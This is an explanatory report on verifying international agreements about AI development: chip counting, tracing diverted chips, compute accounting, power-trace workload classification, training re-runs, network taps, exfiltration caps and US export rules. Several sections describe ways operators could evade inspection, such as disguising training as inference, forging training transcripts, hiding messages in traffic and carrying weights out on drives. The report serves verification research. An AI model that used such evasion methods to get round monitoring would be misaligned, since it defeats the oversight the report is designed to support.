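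Repairs would be the main difficulty. If 5% of the 14,400 chips failed each year (another invented figure), about two a day would need replacing. Each time, someone would have to break the seal, record the old chip's serial number, test the new chip and apply a fresh seal. A resident inspector could do this. Without one, the operator's staff would do it on camera, and inspectors would check a sample of the repairs later. Inspectors would also need to hold the recordings themselves so that the host country couldn't withhold them, as Iran did with footage from the IAEA's cameras when relations broke down.

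### How chips leave the record

Seals and cameras protect only chips that have reached a declared site. Before that, a chip may pass from its manufacturer to a server maker, then a distributor, then a buyer who may resell it. Each company knows its own customer, but no one is required to know the whole chain.

The rack in Shanghai became known because a Chinese company offered it as collateral for a loan, and the lender's filing in November 2026 gave the rack's serial number. Exporting such a rack to China requires a US license. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had built the rack. Gigabyte then traced the serial numbers of the servers in Shanghai to its own shipments to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*.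 Gigabyte said it didn't know how the servers got from Malaysia to China.

The serial numbers showed where the equipment started and where it ended up, but not who moved it. An inspector who visited the Malaysian customer might have discovered that the equipment was missing if she had known what Gigabyte shipped there.

Visits to Megaspeed settled little. The US Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In June 2025, American agents made an on-site check with the Singapore authorities and interviewed a company executive, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that month. Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia* reports that Nvidia later said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence that chips had gone to China. Yet the Commerce Department added Megaspeed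 to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Megaspeed says it follows US export rules. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the American departments announced no charges against it in their statement that month. The public accounts don't give the number of chips the agents or Nvidia counted, or the method they used to choose them. Znews reports that Megaspeed moved its chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, so a check at its Singapore offices could have revealed little about them.

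The seller's records may not have been complete either. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Bloomberg's figure for later imports by a company that Nvidia said it had cut off. If other companies sold Megaspeed those chips, Nvidia's list of direct sales might not show them, but customs records could. Megaspeed has since announced an audit of its restricted chips, according to *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware). The audit's value will depend on whether the auditors choose the sample and get a list from someone other than Megaspeed.

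The total number of diverted chips is unknown. US authorities have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, Business Today reports. A US senator's office cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Both figures cover only discovered cases.

### Registries and location checks

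A chip registry would record each AI chip at the factory and every later change in its owner or location. It would help an inspector mainly by giving her a list that the operator didn't write. If the registry shows 14,400 chips at the site and the operator declares 14,000, she knows to ask about the other 400.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because so few companies make the chips. They would start with chips whose location is known and monitor them from then on. For new chips, monitoring could start at the factory. But Epoch AI had already counted 20.2 million frontier chips, and a new registry would have to rely on old sales records and owners' declarations for those. It would also miss chips from any manufacturer that stayed outside the scheme.

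A location check measures how far a chip could be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, or about 1,000 if the signal travels through optical fiber. An operator can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key and using it on a closer machine. Scher and Thiergart regard theft of the key as the main security problem and think chips probably need better protection against it.

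Such a check could show whether a chip is in Singapore or Shanghai, but not which building it is in. Governments may like this imprecision because it reveals less about their sites. The check can also run every day without a visit. But a chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or in another country, and someone still has to visit the site to find out.

Nvidia has begun to use a version of this. On November 30, 2026, it said it would require companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which already monitors more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of Epoch's total. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will also continue to visit customers to check that products are where they should be. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud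 Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from server data and communication delays. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has not given a timetable for the requirement or the exact method for checking location. Because the software runs on servers that the customer controls, how well it resists tampering by a dishonest customer matters more than how many chips it covers.

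### The Chip Security Act

A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some check of this kind for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's November 30 announcement makes his account easier to believe.

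In early December 2026, the bill was close to passing. According to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. People familiar with the talks said the text had changed little.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The department could choose the mechanism, and one option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's site. Companies would have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had stayed out of forbidden destinations. The department could also record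 every exported chip's location and user, which would begin a registry, but the bill doesn't require it to.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so operators could move evidence before the auditors arrive. The objection is fair, but advance notice matters less for counting chips than for searching computer files. Choosing the sample on the day of the inspection would also limit what an operator could prepare.

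A bigger limitation is that the bill seems to leave out chips that are already abroad and stay put, because the quoted requirement applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country. Auditors would still need consent to enter a building abroad.

The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected from the violations they report. A good tip could help an inspector more than many random checks, because it might lead her to an undeclared room.

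### What anyone has tried

The favorable ratings for these methods are mostly researchers' judgements. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews published work and rates the most advanced documented version of each method on a four-point scale. Scher and Thiergart drew on earlier papers and conversations with experts when they called physical inspection ready to use. Wasil and colleagues relied on similar sources and caution that nobody has yet established how well some of the hardware-based methods work in practice.

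No government or research group appears to have published results from a trial inspection of an AI data center that show how inspectors chose the chips, what they tested and what they missed. American end-use checks and the visits by Nvidia and Super Micro are real inspections, but the public record includes no detection rate for them.

One willing operator could host such a trial without a treaty. A referee would secretly install some decoys, including older chips with copied labels and servers with altered software. Planting them in 1% of the positions would be realistic but uninformative, because 299 random checks would include only about three decoys. Measuring how often inspectors recognize a decoy, to within about ten percentage points, would require them to check about 100 decoys mixed with genuine chips.

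## Can inspectors verify what the chips were used to train?

An inspector can't tell what a site's chips computed by counting them, and looking at the racks won't help much. The same chips can train models, run them, or do scientific work such as simulating the climate. Even an inspector who knew the chips were training a model wouldn't know what kind. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a beneficial model and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

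An inspector might also arrive too late. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each of which can do 10^15 FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume the site achieves 40% of this speed. The site would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If inspectors came every three months, the run could start after one visit and end well before the next. At the site with 14,400 chips, the same run would take about 200 days, so at least two visits would fall within it, but the inspectors would see only that the machines were busy.

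*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and the UK had all relied on developers' own compute figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors could audit a site's use of compute. They would work out how much the site could have computed since the last visit, subtract the compute used by jobs the operator can prove it ran, and see whether enough is left over for a forbidden training run.

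In 90 days, the site with 100,000 chips can do

10^15 × 0.4 × 100,000 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

If the operator proves that its declared jobs used 80% of this, about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP remain unexplained. That is about six times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The operator would have to account for almost 97% of the site's compute to leave too little for even one such run. Under an agreement with a limit of 10^26 FLOP, accounting for 68% would be enough.

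Inspectors would also have to keep a running total of unexplained compute across quarters. If they explained 97% of each quarter's compute, about 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be left over, and a developer could combine the leftover compute from two quarters into a training run above the EU's threshold.

The estimate of what the site could have done is itself uncertain. If the engineers achieved 50% of the chips' top speed instead of 40%, the site did an extra 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP that never appeared in the account. Baker and colleagues note that this percentage can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. They outline three ways to deal with the problem:

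- Inspectors could assume that every declared job ran about as efficiently as possible, and ask the operator to explain any chip-hours beyond that. This would cause trouble for an honest developer with slow code.
- They could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use. But chips in training often repeat a calculation instead of storing its result, so they do more operations than the model strictly needs.
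- They could check that each chip's power use over time matches the pattern expected from the declared job. A cheat might try to reproduce the pattern with less work.

The operator could also overstate how much computation its declared jobs required. Inspectors can look for the same job submitted twice, or for code that does nothing useful, though Baker and colleagues expect useless code to be hard to spot.

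If inspectors can verify nearly everything significant that a data center did, they could also show that no large undeclared training run happened there, because there would be no computing capacity left for one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this argument for secure processors that would sit beside AI chips and record their work.

### Telling training from inference

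Much of the account will usually be inference, so inspectors need to check that the hours recorded as inference weren't training. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly, which leaves a regular pattern in the chips' power draw.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outside observer could recognize the pattern. They used a current sensor to take ten million readings a second from a single Nvidia H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. From 930 five-second recordings, their software separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Weight updates were a particularly clear sign of training. Most of the signal from AI work was below 20 kilohertz, so a much slower and cheaper sensor might work.

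This is a strong result for one chip doing undisguised work. At a site with 100,000 chips and the same error rate, the software would misclassify about 3,000 of them at any moment. Averaging over several hours would remove random errors, but not errors that recur whenever a chip runs a particular job. The 97% figure also excludes 680 recordings that Gargiulo and Kulp made of training disguised as inference in four ways. A cheating operator would presumably try something similar.

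Inspectors have an advantage over general-purpose software because the operator has told them what each chip was supposedly doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test that could use this information. One of its methods learns from labeled examples of training, as most such software does. Another relies on a "replica", a set of separate recordings of individual jobs on the same chip. If inspectors treat any departure from the expected recording as suspicious, they don't have to guess how someone might disguise training. But a harmless software update could also cause a departure. Inspectors might also have to make their recordings on a different chip from the operator's, which would make the comparison less exact.

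Chips also report physical readings, such as power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes software that uses these readings to distinguish training from other work without slowing the chip. An alternative called WAVE, which uses more detailed counters to distinguish types of inference, adds overhead of at least 1,200%. The built-in readings are much more practical, but they reach the inspector through a computer that the operator controls.

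A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install than 100,000 sensors. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site where one large training run shares a meter with many smaller training jobs. To test a detection method, it compares this site with one where inference replaces the large run. An inspector needs to know whether any one run is large, but the smaller jobs have similar power rhythms to the large one, so there are signs of training at both sites.

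Training and inference also overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well each attempt went. Making the attempts is inference, so a site could run mostly inference and still be helping to train a model.

#### Limiting the connections

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart expect that a state determined to cheat could make it hard to classify workloads from power readings. They see more promise in restricting how fast data can move between groups of chips. Each group might contain 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to anything outside the group.

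The slow connection could carry text to and from customers, but not the large updates that chips exchange during a big training run. For a model with a trillion weights, one uncompressed update might be 2 terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at one megabyte a second. A group of 128 chips working alone for 90 days could do only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4% of the EU's threshold.

Inspectors would then check cables instead of interpreting electrical signals, and they wouldn't need access to anyone's code. This seems to suit a site that the operator declares as inference-only. It would not work at a site where the operator is allowed to train large models, and training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

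### Re-running parts of a training run

To find out what a developer trained and on what data, inspectors need the developer's records and a way to detect false ones. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) proposed that a developer could prove it had trained a model by keeping a record that lets someone else repeat the computation. Shavit turned this into a scheme for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, including rules agreed between countries.

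In Shavit's scheme, each chip copies the weights in its memory at random times. The operator stores the copy, and the chip keeps a *hash* of it, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash, but it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same hash. When an inspector later reads the hash from the chip, the developer has to provide the matching file, and then a training transcript showing how it trained those weights.

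An inspector doesn't have to visit every chip. In one of Shavit's examples, an operator owns 100,000 H100s and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a training run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. If each chip copies its weights once every ten days on average, checking 60 random chips a year gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that took part. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would need to check 771 chips to have the same chance.

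Shavit estimated that if there were 10 million chips, about 232 inspectors could find training runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Epoch AI has since counted twice as many chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed. The scheme also needs chips with secure software for saving these hashes, and many older chips may be impossible to upgrade.

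The check of the transcript itself could work as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a hash of each saved copy, as well as hashes of the data and settings.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose some intervals at random.
3. The developer supplies the starting weights, data and settings for each chosen interval, and the inspectors check them against the hashes.
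4. The inspectors repeat the training for that interval and compare the result with the weights that the developer saved at the end of it.

Because the developer hands over the hashes first, it can't rewrite the transcript after learning which intervals the inspectors have chosen. *OVIG* (2026) describes a version in which the end of each interval is also the start of the next, which prevents the developer from supplying a convenient starting point for each interval separately.

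Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Repeating 0.1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10^23 FLOP, or about three days on 1,000 of the same chips. How much inspectors learn from this depends on the length of the intervals. If the transcript has 10,000 intervals, they could repeat ten. Ten chosen at random would include at least one false interval 89% of the time if a fifth of all intervals were false, but only about 10% of the time if 1% were. Shorter intervals would allow more checks with the same compute, but the developer would have to save the weights more often, and each copy of a very large model can take up terabytes.

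#### When honest results don't match

Even an honest re-run may give a slightly different result, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that to 101.

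AI chips split long sums into many parts and can add the parts in varying order, which can slightly change the result. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that these small differences can accumulate over a training run and produce different weights. Inspectors who re-run the training and require identical weights would therefore accuse honest developers, but accepting small differences leaves some room for cheating. Re-running only short intervals of the training reduces the problem because the differences have less time to grow.

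Some developers can get the same result each time they repeat a training run. Baker and colleagues report that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on "fully deterministic" infrastructure. On other hardware, forcing the chips to produce identical results can slow them down.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports encouraging results for inference. Cankaya used software to imitate how different Nvidia chips round numbers. This reproduced a model's outputs exactly without the original type of chip, provided that the operator had recorded the right details.

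*DiFR* (2025) compares each word or word fragment in an output with the prediction of a trusted copy of the model. Using no more than 300 words and fragments, this method almost perfectly distinguished a model's normal output from that of a heavily compressed version. Inspectors could use such methods to confirm an operator's account of the inference its chips ran. Reproducing part of a training run on thousands of connected chips is harder, because a single rounding difference can affect everything that follows.

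#### Forged and missing transcripts

A developer might invent a transcript that passes the checks. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) reports that researchers have forged transcripts for small models under the looser rules of *Proof-of-Learning*. The 2023 paper's stricter rules require the developer to commit in advance to a random order for the training data, which prevents those forgeries. Inspectors can also test whether each saved copy of the model remembers its most recent reported training data better than other data.

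A forger might instead join genuine records of different runs. Only a few intervals would contain a false join, so checking random intervals would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues suggest running quick tests on every interval, for example to look for sudden jumps in the weights.

They consider these defenses powerful but note that researchers have tested them only in limited experiments and that someone may find a new attack. Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to verify because the model produces much of its own training data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance.

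The transcript might also be genuine but belong to a different model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure that calculates a short summary of the finished model's weights and looks for it in the transcript. If the summary isn't there, the inspector rejects the transcript.

These tests only work on training runs that the developer declares. An undeclared run should still leave a gap in the account of the chips' time. Inspectors can count those hours as unexplained whether the transcript is missing because of deceit or a computer crash, so honest developers have a good reason to keep backups. Shavit compares this to a financial audit, in which refusing to cooperate is itself a sign of guilt.

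### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these techniques and several others into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could be enough on its own to verify compliance with rules on large AI projects, and anyone cheating would have to get past every layer in use. The table summarizes their assessment.

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code, data and models the chips ran | Current chips have early versions, which are probably not secure enough against a state |
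| Network taps | What data the chips exchanged | Suitable taps and methods of analysis need development |
| Sensors outside the chips, combined with re-running | Whether power use and other physical signs match the declared work | Electricity meters exist, but important parts of the method are unsolved |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees choose to report | Other fields have them, and they need little new technology |
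| Staff interviews | What employees reveal when questioned | Other fields use them, with uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | What spying and intercepted communications reveal | States already do this, but others can't easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Their success depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. Baker and colleagues think a cheater could probably get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially.

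Security features inside the chip would give the most direct view of its work, but they are hard to protect when the operator has physical possession of the chip. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. The H100 already counts the operations it performs, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these counters the weakest option for checking a compute cap against a dishonest operator, because engineers designed them for finding software faults and software can access them. It cites an estimate that secure features of this kind would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

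The layers are also less independent than they may appear in the table. Taps and sensors both have to be installed correctly, and inspectors need secure computers to analyze the recordings from both. An operator who compromised those computers could defeat both layers at once.

### Recording the network traffic

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Inspectors could place taps inside the data center, between servers or individual chips, to check whether the traffic fits the declared work. They would have to keep a random sample of the data, because at 100 gigabytes a second, a typical speed for connections between servers, one tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such data that the chips ran only the declared program.

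*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable that connects the chips to the outside world. The taps would calculate hashes of all the data going in and out. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking.

These taps are meant to stop the operator from sending the results of a secret training run out over the cables unnoticed. They wouldn't reveal the run while it was going on inside the building, but they would still be valuable, because a model is much less useful if it can't leave the building or serve anyone outside. The design includes a gateway to remove messages hidden in the timing or format of the traffic, which hashes can't catch.

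Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other, because a simple optical splitter can divide the light in a fiber so that each side can examine the same signal with its own equipment. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap compared with a data center. Building the device would be a good way to find out whether the design works.

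### A data center that both sides can check

Re-running a training interval requires the developer's weights, data and code, which may be worth billions of dollars. The developer won't give these to a foreign government, which in turn won't trust a test run on the developer's own machines. Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford propose a mutually verified data center that would run the checks while keeping the weights, data and code secret.

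Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share a small site of this kind. The inspecting side supplies the chips and guards them, so that it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the surrounding building. It decides what information may leave, blocks radio signals, and searches people for storage devices on their way out.

The computers might output only whether the developer passed or failed each test. Ten thousand such results contain at most 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, which is far less than the weights of a large model, which can fill a terabyte. A result can still reveal something sensitive if the inspecting side chooses its tests cleverly, so the two sides would need to agree on the tests.

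This arrangement makes it hard to investigate unexpected results. A human auditor would want to look at the details and try another test, but each new detail reveals more information. Baker and colleagues mention a possible solution from the Oxford proposal, which is to physically isolate volunteer auditors. They also suggest using AI auditors whose memory the two sides could erase afterwards, if such systems become reliable enough.

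A re-run is most likely to match the original if it uses the same kind of chip, but the inspecting side may suspect that the manufacturer has built a hidden flaw into it. Imitating the chip in software on a trusted computer would avoid that risk. However, one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes about 10,000 times as much computation, which would make it practical only for very small tests.

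Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the projects governments would need to start early. Without it, a developer might still cooperate with inspectors on a model with few commercial secrets, but probably not on its best model.

### What people on site add to the instruments

People have to install the sensors and taps. An inspector has to confirm that the taps cover every cable and that no server gets electricity from a second supply or a hidden generator, and someone has to check that the instruments stay in place. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a system for rival states, calls for cameras, sensors or guards to constantly monitor the cables, the perimeter, and everyone who enters, because a seal or tamper-resistant case may not stop a government with enough time to study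 it.

A person could also carry a disk out of the building. Network taps can't detect that, so their value depends on who controls the exits.

The operator will want to inspect the instruments too, since a foreign government could use them to spy. Both sides could take apart a random sample of them to look for unauthorized parts. Inspectors could then read the stored data on site while the operator watches, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. The instruments would then never need an outside connection.

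Human inspectors are most useful when a sensor reading doesn't make sense. Suppose the sensors show 2,000 chips working hard for three days when the operator logged them as idle. That is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2% of the EU's threshold. The sensors may be faulty, a technician may have forgotten to record a test, or the chips may have been doing part of a longer secret run. An inspector at the site could replace a sensor and question the technician that afternoon. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the answers were unsatisfactory, inspectors could request a focused investigation, then closer monitoring, and eventually a temporary shutdown of the chips.

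The two governments would need to agree on such a procedure beforehand. The working draft warns that if inspectors routinely accepted malfunctions as an excuse, a cheater could use them to explain away violations, but that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. It recommends testing the equipment first to learn which false alarms are common.

Even rare false alarms would create a lot of work at a large site. If each of 100,000 sensors gave one every ten years, the site would have about 27 a day. An inspector who visited every three months would find nearly 2,500 each time.

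## What can inspection establish when weights can be copied and work can move?

Suppose the official from country A has correctly counted the chips at the data center in country B, accounted for almost all of their time and re-run parts of the declared training run. She still doesn't know who else has a copy of the model, or whether these chips did the whole job or only a share of it, and she can't find out by doing more work at the same site.

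Copying the model is easy. If it has a trillion weights and each is a 16-bit number, the file contains

10^12 × 16 = 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 terabytes

A portable drive that fits in a coat pocket can hold a two-terabyte file of model weights. An ordinary data center connection of 10 gigabits a second can send it in just under 27 minutes. Developers can also store each weight in fewer bits, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the file shrinks to half a terabyte and takes less than seven minutes to send.

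### What a visit can show about weights

An inspector can confirm that a file is the one the developer registered. When training ends, the developer gives the inspectorate a hash of the weights. On a later visit, the inspector calculates the hash of the file at the site and compares the two. If they match, the files are almost certainly identical, and the inspectorate never has to hold the weights. The inspector has to do the calculation on a computer she trusts, since the operator's machine could display the expected hash without calculating it.

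A mismatch is harder to interpret. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, so if a developer trains the model a little more, the new file will match nothing on the register. Hashes are also a poor way to search for stray copies, because an altered or encrypted copy won't match. Comparing a model's answers with those of a trusted copy is less sensitive to small changes, but the inspector can do this only if someone is willing to run the model for her.

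Even perfect identification can't show that no other copy exists, because copying a file, unlike removing uranium from a store, leaves nothing missing. Inspectors have to rely on indirect evidence, such as logs of who has read the file and lists of authorized copies. A trillion weights fill the memory of about 25 H100s, so the site with 14,400 chips could be running several hundred authorized copies at once.

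Monitoring also has to start before training ends. If the weights sat on an unmonitored computer for a week, no later inspection can rule out a copy made that week. Developers save intermediate weights during training, and those from the last few days may be almost as good as the finished model. Re-running parts of a training run works better if the developer saves more of these intermediate copies, but each one is another file to guard.

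### Limits on outgoing data

If inspectors can't detect a copy after it leaves, they can try to make it leave very slowly. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for protecting valuable models, calls for hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the area holding the weights. At 1 megabit a second, the 2-terabyte file would take about 185 days to leave. The cap works even if nobody notices the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, no thief can have taken more than that, whatever the method.

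The time needed to copy a model out depends on its file size as much as on the cap. The 4-bit version would take about 46 days, so whoever sets the cap should base it on the smallest version of the model that would still be worth stealing.

A cap on outgoing data would also restrict legitimate users, whose answers have to leave through the same connection. Suppose that each of the site's 14,400 chips produces 1,000 word fragments a second, of four characters each. On these rough guesses, the site would produce about 460 megabits of plain text a second. A cap of 1 megabit a second would block more than 99% of it. A cap high enough to let all the text through would also let the weights out in less than ten hours if they replaced the text entirely, or in about 40 days if someone hid them in 1% of the traffic.

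The standard's method assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where they aren't, the standard calls for other controls. The assumption is more likely to hold at a site that only trains models than at one that serves millions of customers.

The operator can reduce this burden by moving systems that need a lot of data inside the boundary, or by processing outputs there and sending out only the results. Text also compresses much better than weights do, so a site can apply a tighter cap if it compresses its answers first. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable models might only answer short questions from a weaker model outside the boundary, which would write the full reply. That would allow a much tighter cap, but customers would no longer get the best model's own writing.

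*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing data. It recommends additional measures, such as requiring every message that leaves an inference server to answer an incoming request, so that nobody inside can send data unprompted.

These measures all suit a company that wants to protect its weights from thieves, but an inspector may be dealing with a company or government that wants to move them. That company or government would own the device that enforces the cap, and it could send in as many requests as it liked. As with network taps, country A could rely on the cap only if its inspectors had vetted the device and controlled the cables and exits. Otherwise, someone could avoid a six-month delay by carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized disk.

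### The American export control on weights

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in January 2025 in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), reasoning that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". A transfer takes closer to half an hour, but the concern still holds.

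The control covered the most advanced closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Exporting those weights to any country required a license, with exceptions for some low-risk destinations. BIS wanted companies to store the weights abroad only under strict security conditions. Customers abroad could still use the models over a network, since that doesn't give them the weights.

The security conditions were the useful part for inspection, because an inspector can check locks, access logs and limits on outgoing data at a known storage site. Inspectors never had the chance to do so under this rule, because companies didn't have to comply until May 15, 2025, and BIS announced that month that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the control in November 2026.

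### Renting chips in another country

A customer can use chips without possessing them by sending code and data over a network and downloading the result. The chips stay where the exporter said they would be, so an ordinary end-use check could be favorable even if the customer could not legally have bought them.

According to the National Law Review (2026), Chinese companies in the mid-2020s couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could rent time on them abroad. This became a large business in Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's top importers of AI chips.

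Developers sometimes move training data abroad by plane. Huang and Lin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. The engineers' employer, a Chinese AI developer that the article doesn't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center.

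The engineers flew because sending the data over the internet could have taken months (about 74 days at 100 megabits a second). They returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. Sending those results at the same speed would have taken less than a day. Inspectors might therefore have had a better chance of noticing the project by checking large deliveries of data going into a data center than by checking what came out, though plenty of honest customers deliver large amounts of data too.

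An inspector who visited that spring could have counted every server correctly and found nothing wrong. On paper, the customer was a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The Chinese developer had previously used a subsidiary in Singapore, but Huang and Lin report that the data center asked it to use a Malaysian entity, which the companies thought might attract less scrutiny. By making that request, the data center helped make its own customer records less informative to an inspector.

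She would also have needed Malaysia's help. After the report appeared, the trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that AI servers were not controlled goods under that law and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions. It did offer to help other governments monitor trade in goods those governments control. Malaysia has since moved toward closer oversight. In November 2026, its trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

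### The remote access rule of November 2026

The United States now uses export licensing to control large-scale rental of computing power. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or one of about 20 other countries under US arms embargoes.

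Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. The National Law Review calculates that a customer would cross the threshold with 758 H100s, 334 of the newer B200s, or four GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each.

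If 758 H100s ran for a year at 40% of their top speed, they would do about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under what is needed to train one model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If each of the 300 servers in Malaysia held eight H100s, together they would have had about 38 million TPP, more than three times the American threshold.

#### What an inspector at one site could see of it

Suppose a Chinese company's subsidiary rents 500 H100s at the data center in country B and another 400 at a sister site 300 kilometers away. Each rental is below the threshold, but together they come to about 14.2 million TPP. The rule adds them up if the sites are "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data to each other as a single system. An inspector visiting only one site would see a customer well within the limit.

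The inspector could look for signs of the other site, such as a private cable or software that sends jobs elsewhere. But a digital link is enough to make two data centers count as linked, and engineers can change it without touching a rack. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for companies to raise in public comments. A customer's share can also change from week to week, so she would need months of records rather than the allocation on the day of her visit.

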